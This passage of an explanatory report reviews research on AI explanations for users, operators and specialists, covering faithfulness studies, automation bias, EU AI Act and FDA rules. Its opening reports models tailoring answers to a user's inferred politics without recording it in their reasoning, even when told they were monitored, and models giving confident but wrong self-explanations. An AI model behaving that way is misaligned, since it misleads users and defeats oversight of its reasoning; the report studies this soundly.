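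*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to a personal assistant that can read its user's messages. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has information about the user's politics. When an answer matched the user's views, the study checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. They also recorded it less often when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's own message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. A user could therefore ask for advice, receive her own opinion back and take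 it as independent confirmation.

A chatbot's reasons can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

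(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, they would remove 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, of the mistakes. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on into four men and swerving into four women. It drove straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

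Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own.

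Karvonen and colleagues also show how hard it would be for a user to guess the real cause of a model's behaviour. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. By editing the prompt and running it again, they traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when they changed the phrase to "I love being accepted". When they trained models to explain such behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

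Counterfactuals from chatbots have a similar problem. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models what would have changed their predictions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. The models usually named a change that worked, but it was the smallest possible change only 3% of the time. When asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered in 46% of cases with the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet and four floors. Similarly, telling the loan applicant that she would have been approved if she were a millionaire wouldn't tell her how much more she needed. When asked for the smallest change, the models often named one too small to alter the prediction. On the income data, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

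A user can't find out whether an explanation reflects how the chatbot reached its answer by asking it to explain itself again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's answers and explanations can both vary when the same question is repeated, so a single explanation isn't good evidence either way. Research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models sometimes continue reasoning long after reaching one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as sufficient for interpretability until someone has verified it.

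### A standard for general users

A defensible standard for this group would start from the four tasks:

| Task | What the system's owner should provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the output | What it means for the person's decision, in words that untrained readers interpret as intended |
| Decide whether to rely on it | How often it is wrong in similar cases, whether this case is unusual, and who built and tested the system |
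| Contest it | The facts it used about the person, the reasons that actually counted, and somebody with the power to correct the decision |
| Change the result | Several changes the person could make, each of which the owner has tried on the system |

This is more than either law requires. Much of it takes little effort, since a lender can test a counterfactual by rerunning the application with a different figure. Verifying a chatbot's reasons is harder, and until its developer has done so, the chatbot should present them only as arguments for the answer.

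Asking users whether they are satisfied won't show that a system meets this standard. Phillips and colleagues list satisfaction questionnaires, including an Explanation Satisfaction Scale, alongside tests of what people can do with an explanation, and the two can give different results. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the eight-input model without coefficients, but they followed it no more closely. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, making explanations longer was enough to raise confidence. A lender could probably raise its ratings with a longer and friendlier letter, even if the reasons in it were false.

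## What employed operators need when they act on an output

The telephone adviser might read sixty of the antibiotic system's recommendations in a day, while a patient might read one a year. Unlike the patient, she has training and written instructions, but she has only a few minutes for each call and must answer to her employer if a caller comes to harm.

An employed operator can usually accept an output, override it, or escalate the case to someone with more time or authority. The adviser can only accept or escalate, so she mainly needs to know whether to act on this output now. She has to decide before the call ends, whereas a patient can think about the advice overnight.

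Factory staff work under similar pressure. *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, by Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, draws on talks with industrial partners to describe three kinds of user. A machine operator has little time and only needs to spot a model's obvious mistakes in one step of the process. A domain expert also has to catch subtler mistakes, and an AI expert has to find out why the model makes them. Mendoza and colleagues therefore planned the shortest explanations for machine operators, but had not yet tested whether these work.

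### Confidence, limits and warnings

Knowing how the system calculated a probability doesn't tell the adviser whether to act on it. Knowing how often similar outputs are wrong is more useful. Suppose the tester takes her 1,000 past cases, 100 of which the system got wrong, and sorts them by the probability it gave:

| Probability of a bacterial illness | Cases | Wrong outputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
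| Below 20% | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 20% to 80% | 200 | 56 | 28% |
| Above 80% | 100 | 9 | 9% |

If the employer tells advisers to send every caller in the middle row to a doctor, they will escalate a fifth of their calls and catch 56 of the 100 errors. The error rate among the calls they still handle themselves will be 5.5% instead of 10%. Advisers need only a coloured banner to follow this rule.

However, a system can produce a confident output for a case it wasn't built for. A model built only for adults might return 4% for a toddler, which looks like one of its safest outputs. The screen could require the patient's age and withhold a recommendation for a child, so that the adviser doesn't have to remember the restriction.

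She also needs a warning when something abnormal has happened, such as a software update that stops the form from recording swollen lymph nodes. The coefficients wouldn't reveal this, because the model would be working as usual on incomplete information.

### When controllers want an explanation

Air traffic controllers have extensive training and very little time. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, who had 7.8 years' experience on average. Each session lasted between two and three and a half hours. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector at peak time, when an AI system detected a conflict between two aircraft and suggested turning one and changing the other's altitude. They then considered 11 goals they might have, and said for each whether they would accept the advice and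 whether they would need an explanation. These are some of the results:

| Controller's situation | Needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning new strategies from the system | 6 of 8 |
| Asking why two similar conflicts received different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |
| Doubting a new system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
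| Agreeing with the advice | None, but 1 on request |

The controllers wanted explanations most for reports and conversations with supervisors. Yet when they ranked the goals, they put these two last and safety first. (With only eight people, the differences in ranking could be due to chance.)

Controllers disagreed about whether explanations would be useful while they were handling live traffic. One saw little need for an explanation of advice they had already rejected, and didn't want to spend time analysing the system's reasoning. Another thought that a controller who distrusted the system would distrust its explanations too. But others said an explanation could change their minds, especially if the system had noticed something they had missed. Several wanted to choose when explanations appeared, for example with a "Why?" button, and to see more detail later when they reviewed radar recordings.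 Some of the details they asked for, such as safety margins, concerned the traffic rather than the algorithm.

The demand for explanations in reports calls for some caution, because two controllers pointed out that AI could write a report that protected them. Such a report might give a justification for the decision, in the ISO/IEC sense, but an accident investigator would need to know what caused the decision.

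Interviews about an imaginary system can't establish whether explanations improve decisions. Fennedy and colleagues also review earlier prototype trials, which give some support to the controllers' reservations. In two, controllers preferred the version without an explanation. In another, showing more about how the system had reached its advice had no overall effect on the measured outcomes, including acceptance and workload. Controllers who saw charts of the factors behind predicted take-off delays complained that the factors had little operational relevance.

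### Explanations that cost time

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) measured the decisions of three professional fraud analysts as they reviewed real past transactions from a large online retailer. The retailer uses a model to give each transaction a risk score. It automatically approves most low-scoring transactions and rejects very high-scoring ones, so analysts mainly see the doubtful cases in between. About 15% of these were fraudulent.

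The analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They judged 500 transactions in each condition:

| What the analysts saw | Average time | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Revenue lost through mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 79 seconds | 77% | 49% | 9.5% |
| Details and risk score | 51 seconds | 82% | 49% | 8.9% |
| Details, score and an explanation (three methods) | 58–67 seconds | 81–83% | 38–41% | 9.7–11.6% |
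| Details, score and a fake explanation listing random inputs | 56 seconds | 83% | 39% | 9.0% |

The score alone made analysts much faster. Most of the saving came from escalating 2.2% of transactions instead of 5.9%, because each escalation added a ten-minute penalty to the measured time.

Each explanation listed the six inputs that had influenced the score most. Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. Analysts caught less fraud and lost more revenue with them, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. With SHAP, the slowest method, each transaction took 16 seconds longer to review than with the score alone. For a team that reviews 1,800 transactions a day, that would add eight hours of work daily.

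The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with LIME, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone. The fake explanations brought their confidence back down, but their decisions were no worse. They could apparently tell a reasonable explanation from an unreasonable one, but even the reasonable ones didn't help them decide. In interviews afterwards, they suggested using explanations to rearrange the screen and bring the relevant details forward, which would save them from reading everything.

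These results conflict with Mestre and colleagues' view that fraud analysts need explanations of individual inputs to make accurate overrides faster. Mestre and colleagues also recommend counterfactuals for payments under review, which this experiment didn't test.

The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations over time. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the score made them faster but much less accurate, and explanations restored some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the earlier experiment's design could explain why the results differ. Half of its transactions were fraudulent, analysts couldn't escalate, and every mistake counted equally, regardless of the transaction's value.

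### Right and wrong advice

An employer also needs to know what staff do when the system is wrong. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for public benefits and had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Thirty-one, chosen at random, worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

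Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored 57%. Those with the most accurate, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. A typical question took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion. The last column below is calculated from their results, and gives how often a chatbot would have to be right before caseworkers did better with it than without it:

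| Difficulty | Correct without a suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

Caseworkers accepted correct chatbot suggestions 73% of the time, but when a suggestion was wrong, they rejected it and found the right answer only 19% of the time. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while a wrong one lowered it by about 45. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would therefore make staff more accurate on hard questions but less accurate on easy ones. The estimates for easy questions are rough because there were only four of them, but an employer could reasonably switch suggestions off for questions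 that staff already answer well.

Caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, with no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. As a result, they accepted too much bad advice and rejected too much good advice. Telling them to trust the chatbot more would have helped those with a good one and harmed the others. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

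The researchers didn't compare different explanations, and they asked caseworkers not to look anything up, although caseworkers could do so at work if they had time. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant rule word for word alongside each of the chatbot's suggestions, so that caseworkers can check them. The quoted rule would explain why an answer is right, not how the chatbot produced it.

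Confidence scores may not improve operators' accuracy if staff and the chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. Evidence that warnings work is limited, and they could also make staff distrust correct suggestions. Giving operators confidence scores and warnings is therefore reasonable but unproven, and an employer should test both on its own staff.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it enough. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, the caseworkers without a chatbot usually got easy questions right, but most of those who received a wrong suggestion got them wrong.

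The habit is understandable. If the antibiotic system is right on 95% of the calls an adviser handles, checking its advice will usually seem like a waste of time. She may also find it easier to defend a mistake she made by following the system than one she made by overruling it.

An explanation can strengthen automation bias by directing attention to the evidence for an output. Suppose the adviser's screen lists a cough and a runny nose as reasons to suspect a virus. She confirms that the caller has both, feels that she has checked the advice, and never asks about swollen glands. Reading the explanation also takes time she could have used to ask another question. And because people expect someone competent to give reasons, a system that gives them may seem more competent than it is.

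There is some evidence that explanations can make automation bias worse. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led people to trust biased models. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its largest mistake. The fraud analysts became more confident but didn't make better decisions. However, their experiment didn't measure how often the analysts followed a misleading score, so it can't show whether explanations worsened their automation bias.

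One possible remedy is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the system's. When participants did this in the apartment-price experiments, visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. But this takes time and only works when operators can judge the case themselves. A caseworker can do that for an easy benefits question, but the telephone adviser can't for a throat infection, so she depends more on clear limits and escalation rules.

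### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with the people who work with high-risk systems. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work, as the telephone adviser's employer does.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and supply instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight |
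| 14 | Provider, with some measures for the deployer to carry out | Enable the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

These requirements fit the operator's main question fairly well because they focus on limits, malfunctions and the power to override. None of them obliges a provider to show staff how the model calculated each output.

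The weakness of the Act's requirements is that they don't say how well staff must perform. A provider might try to satisfy the requirement about automation bias with a paragraph in a manual, but staff who know about the bias may still miss a wrong output. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical practitioners about the Act for *From Regulation to Interaction*. One complained that it "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Several feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to comply.

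None of the three articles applies yet. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left their wording unchanged but postponed them:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk systems that are, or are safety components of, products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The antibiotic system would belong here if it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

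Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendments also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly, so a factory operator may have to rely on machinery law for similar protection.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to technical standards arriving late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, when the publication was updated. That standard covers providers' quality management, so providers still had no harmonised standard for making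 outputs interpretable to staff.

### Training and poor design

If the standard assumes operators are trained, a supplier could use training to hide a poor design. Suppose the antibiotic system's banner turns green whenever the probability is low, even for a toddler. The supplier could add an age check, or it could tell employers to teach advisers that green doesn't count for children. The second option costs the supplier almost nothing and shifts the blame to the adviser, because if she forgets the rule during a busy shift, she has failed to follow her training.

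Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce risks first through design, as far as technically feasible, and also to supply information and, where appropriate, training. Providers can't assume that every employer trains its staff to a high standard. The 2026 amendments weakened the general duty in Article 4, so employers now have to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Union said that a stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller businesses. Article 26 still requires competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems.

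Training is still a legitimate part of the standard, since nobody expects an untrained person to direct aircraft. It also lets operators learn how the system works when they have time to think about it. All eight controllers in the study by Fennedy and colleagues said explanations had been very important in their training, where instructors could pause a simulation to discuss it. The telephone adviser could learn in a classroom why the system misjudges toddlers, and would then need only a short reminder during a call.

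But an employer has to test whether the training works. Experience of the job is no substitute, as the caseworkers' results suggest. In a useful test, staff would handle realistic cases at normal speed, some of them with outputs that the tester knows to be wrong. Testing new staff alongside trained staff would also reveal how much the system depends on training. These are invented results for two versions of the adviser's screen:

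| | Wrong outputs that new staff escalate | Wrong outputs that trained staff escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 30% | 70% |
| Redesigned screen | 60% | 75% |

The original screen is much riskier, because its safety depends on every adviser having completed the course and remembering it. A test of trained staff alone would make the screens look almost equally good. The tester would also have to count the correct outputs each group escalated, since an adviser who sent every caller to a doctor would catch every error.

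Staff forget what they learn in training, and a software update can make it out of date. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers, reports that use tended to decline and that adoption needed continuing support from employers. An employer that relies on training should therefore repeat the test after a few months and after any major change to the system.

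## What domain specialists need, and what specialist knowledge does not protect against

The telephone adviser can escalate a doubtful recommendation, but the infectious-disease physician can also say what is medically wrong with it. She knows things about infections and about her patient that she didn't learn from the antibiotic system. An explanation helps her mainly by letting her compare the system's reasons with that knowledge.

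The system gives the patient with a fever, a cough and a runny nose a 9% chance of a bacterial illness. The physician feels the patient's neck and finds swollen lymph nodes. If her screen lists the symptoms the system used, she can see that nobody entered the swollen nodes. Adding them raises the score from −2.3 to −1.2 and the probability to 23%. That is still below the cut-off, but it might be high enough for her to take a throat swab.

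She can also notice a reason that makes no medical sense. Suppose the neural network lowered its estimate because the form came from a particular clinic. The physician might guess that this clinic sees few children, who get bacterial throat infections more often than adults do. But the patient's own age is a better guide than the clinic's address, and if this patient is a child, the network has made a mistake that she can correct.

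Some cases are exceptions because of a fact that isn't among the system's inputs. For example, a patient's brother might have a laboratory-confirmed bacterial throat infection. A probability of 9% means odds of about 1 to 10. If the physician thinks that living with an infected person multiplies the odds by five, they become 5 to 10, or a probability of 33%. But if the system has already taken the brother's infection into account, she is counting it twice and the probability is still 9%.

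| What the physician has to do | What lets her do it |
|---|---|
| Compare the system's grounds with what she knows | The facts it used about this patient, and how much each one counted |
| Spot an implausible reason | A complete list of inputs, including non-medical ones, and evidence that the list describes the real model |
| Recognise an exception | What the system leaves out, whose cases the developers trained it on, and how often it is wrong about similar patients |

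Experts tend to rely on gist, so a clinician may ignore the decimals in a tool's output, but she needs the list of inputs. She can study much of the other information about the tool before her clinic adopts it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, suggests seven questions to ask about any clinical AI tool, including which decision it changes, whether the developers studied similar patients and who bears the consequences when it is wrong. A tool that "predicts deterioration" fails the question about which decision it changes if nobody can say what a nurse or doctor should do differently when the warning appears.

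Developers don't always give specialists the information they want. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential inputs and believe they have explained the model. The clinicians or road-safety managers who receive it want to know why one input outranks another, what would happen to the prediction if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data in all conditions, none of which they can learn from a ranking.

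### US law on clinical decision software

In the United States, whether a regulator oversees a piece of medical software can depend on who reads its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some software from the definition of a device, in what is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software must meet four criteria:

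1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

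The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on these criteria. The FDA issued it on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It isn't legally binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the statute.

Software that advises patients or their caregivers can't meet the third criterion, however well it explains itself, and so it remains a device. (The FDA (2026) adds that it doesn't enforce the device rules for some of this software, under separate policies.) This is how the criteria would probably apply to different versions of the antibiotic system:

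| Version | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A physician enters symptoms and can review the basis of the advice | Free of device regulation in practice |
| A physician enters symptoms but can't find out which ones counted | Device |
| A physician enters symptoms and the system also analyses a photograph of the throat | Device |
| A telephone adviser with no health care licence enters symptoms | Device |
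| A patient enters symptoms in an app | Device |

The top row includes "in practice" because the FDA thinks that software offering a single specific answer, rather than a set of options, doesn't strictly meet the third criterion. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. One of its examples, which is close to the antibiotic system, is software that recommends a particular antibiotic to a professional based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use.

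The FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion resemble the physician's list above. Developers should state which patients the software is for, which information it needs and why, and how they built and tested it, in enough detail for a professional to judge whether the data represent her own patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected entries. The agency wants all this in plain language, with the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the reader.

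In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software that reads a patient's records after a mammogram and lists options for follow-up is still a device and doesn't qualify for the exemption. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and they tell the professional what it is for and how well it performed overall. That isn't enough, because she can't see which items in the record it considered or which mattered most, and she can't check whether the developers kept the training and test cases separate.

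Urgency also rules it out. The FDA assumes that a professional who has to act at once won't have time to review anything, and that automation bias gets worse under pressure. The National Law Review points out that many health care settings could count as time-critical.

The law's standard depends on the audience, but it doesn't follow the boundaries between general users, operators and specialists. The FDA counts as a professional anyone whom a state or other governing body licenses, registers or certifies to provide care. A registered nurse answering the telephone would qualify, although she may know little more than the adviser about which throat infections are bacterial. The law lets a professional's review replace the regulator's, and keeps the regulator involved when no qualified person is there to review. It doesn't require a simpler explanation for patients and a fuller one for physicians.

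Relying on professionals to review the basis of a recommendation is reasonable only if they actually catch the bad ones. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases", so a product can often qualify based on what it displays, even if no one has measured whether physicians notice its mistakes.

### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tests this assumption most directly, through a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

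The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more with a model's predictions. The researchers used a normal model for three of these patients and one they had made systematically biased for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of images.

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy |
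|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. The plausible range is from a further loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2.

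The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any physician knows that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia. But a highlighted patch on an X-ray isn't labeled "bone density", and a clinician may have thought it marked the lung behind the bone. If so, the clinicians had the medical knowledge they needed, but the explanation didn't help them use it. An explanation in words might have worked better, though the experiment didn't test one.

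The study is a limited guide to the FDA's exemption. The exemption does not cover software that analyses X-rays, which counts as a device, and a physician may find it easier to question a list of symptoms than a coloured image. The clinicians also worked through written cases rather than treating patients. But the study still gives a regulator who wants to rely on professional review good reason to ask for evidence that such review works for the product in question.

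### Radiologists and other physicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested general hospital clinicians. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists, who specialize in reading X-rays, with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Everyone reviewed eight cases, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of the cases included an explanation, in the form of arrows pointing to the area of the X-ray that the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

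The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points. The radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, the less specialised physicians were right 87% of the time and the radiologists 95%. The radiologists may have had little room to improve, since on the hardest case the arrows seemed to help them too.

However, the advice was always correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate when the participant agreed with it. Someone who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether physicians saw more or just followed the advice more often. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that participants in an earlier experiment with the same cases often failed to reject wrong advice, and they suspect the same would have happened here. Also, a human radiologist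 drew the arrows, so they showed where a competent reader would look. A real system might highlight something quite different.

Radiologists were more confident in their diagnoses, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, when they believed the advice came from an AI system, but they were not significantly more accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have regarded the AI as an independent check on their own reading.

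More recent evidence doesn't favour explanations much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the conditions in that order, so practice may also account for some of the improvement. The evidence on specialists is also thinner than the number of publications suggests. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and the one it considered most rigorous tested 118 non-experts.

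### Judging reasons separately from answers

All these experiments measured diagnoses. But a specialist's particular contribution is to recognise when a system has reached the right answer for a bad reason, because it may get the next case wrong. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* (2024) reports a small study in which experts were asked about a model's answers and its reasons separately. The experts first used data from five people to judge whether each had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. They then saw the model's prediction and the reasons for it.

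In 71% of their responses, the experts accepted both the prediction and the reasons. In 14%, they thought the prediction was right but the reasons were wrong. An accuracy test would have missed all of these objections because it checks only the prediction.

In the remaining 15% of responses, the experts thought the prediction was wrong, although the researchers had chosen only cases that the model got right. The experts' own diagnoses were correct 43 times out of 55, and most of their errors concerned mild cognitive impairment. A specialist's objection is therefore evidence of a fault but doesn't prove one. Some of the objections to the model's reasons may also have been mistaken, and asking the same experts again can't settle whether they were.

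A physician who sees an unfamiliar reason for a model's output shouldn't assume it is nonsense, because the model might have found a real pattern that medicine doesn't know about yet. But she would be right to want more evidence before acting on it, and the developer is responsible for supplying that evidence.

Researchers can test whether specialists notice bad explanations by deliberately including some. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), clinicians chose an insulin dose first on their own, then with an AI's suggested dose, and then with both the suggestion and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation so that each input appeared with another input's contribution. Experts checked that none of the shuffled items described a rare but possible situation. This is a better test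 than asking specialists whether they like an explanation, but it covers only reasons that are medically absurd. A specialist could pass it and still accept a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the suggested dose.

### Two kinds of expertise

Doctors can't tell from medical knowledge whether a sensible explanation gives the real reason for a model's output. Lago and colleagues, who work at the FDA, call an explanation *plausible* if it matches what an expert would point to, such as the part of a mammogram that contains the lesion. A radiologist can judge that by looking at the image. Somebody has to experiment on the model to judge whether the explanation is also faithful to it, for example by removing the supposedly important input and checking whether the output changes.

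Expertise in machine learning protects against other mistakes. Here are four faults that the antibiotic system could have:

| Fault | Physician | Technical specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody entered this patient's swollen lymph nodes | Notices when she examines the patient | Can't see it in the data |
| The table of contributions describes an approximation of the network | Can't tell | Can compare the two |
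| Some patients are in both the training data and the test data, so the accuracy figure is too high | Probably won't think of it | Checks for it routinely |
| The developers counted an illness as bacterial whenever a doctor had prescribed antibiotics | Knows that doctors also prescribe them for viruses | Knows how the developers defined the outcome |

Neither the technical specialist nor the physician would find the last fault alone. The technical specialist might see nothing strange in using prescriptions as the outcome, and the physician might never learn that the developers had done so. The system would then score well at predicting what doctors prescribe, but its output would be presented as the chance of a bacterial illness.

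The two groups interpret even a simple accuracy figure differently. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites fieldwork in which business analysts used a model's accuracy score to judge whether the model was good or bad, while data scientists wanted to know which kinds of error lay behind the score. The kind of error matters a great deal for the antibiotic system, because missing a bacterial infection and prescribing an unnecessary drug do different harm.

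*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) suggests a procedure that could combine both kinds of knowledge. Someone sorts the outputs into correct and incorrect ones and compares which inputs contributed most to each. For example, a runny nose might turn up unusually often among the bacterial infections that the antibiotic system missed. The technical specialist can find that pattern but may not be able to explain it. The physician might realise that many of these patients had hay fever, so their runny noses were not a sign of a virus. According to the checklist, the same inputs often dominate both correct and incorrect outputs, in which case the comparison reveals little.

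*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024), a doctoral thesis based partly on reviews of earlier research, describes a gap opening between new experts, who understand AI but have little experience in their field, and older ones, who have deep experience but few computing skills. This suggests that younger doctors who have grown up with AI will not necessarily combine the two roles, as a hospital might hope. Simkute also found that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their work, and she recommends continuing contact between experts and developers rather than a better screen alone. That seems sensible for the fault with the prescriptions, which an hour's conversation would probably reveal.

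### When technical training misleads

A 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues examined how data scientists use interpretability tools, and Ehsan and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations can create over-trust and a false sense of security. The tools have changed since then, but training in AI still doesn't guarantee that specialists will read their output sceptically.

Ehsan and colleagues looked at what such training does to people's reactions. They compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots took exactly the same steps and had the same successes and failures. They differed only in what appeared beside them on the screen:

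- One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- Another just announced its actions, such as "I will stand still."
- The last displayed five unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how valuable each available action was. Participants didn't know this, and nothing showed which number belonged to which action, so the display was close to useless as an explanation.

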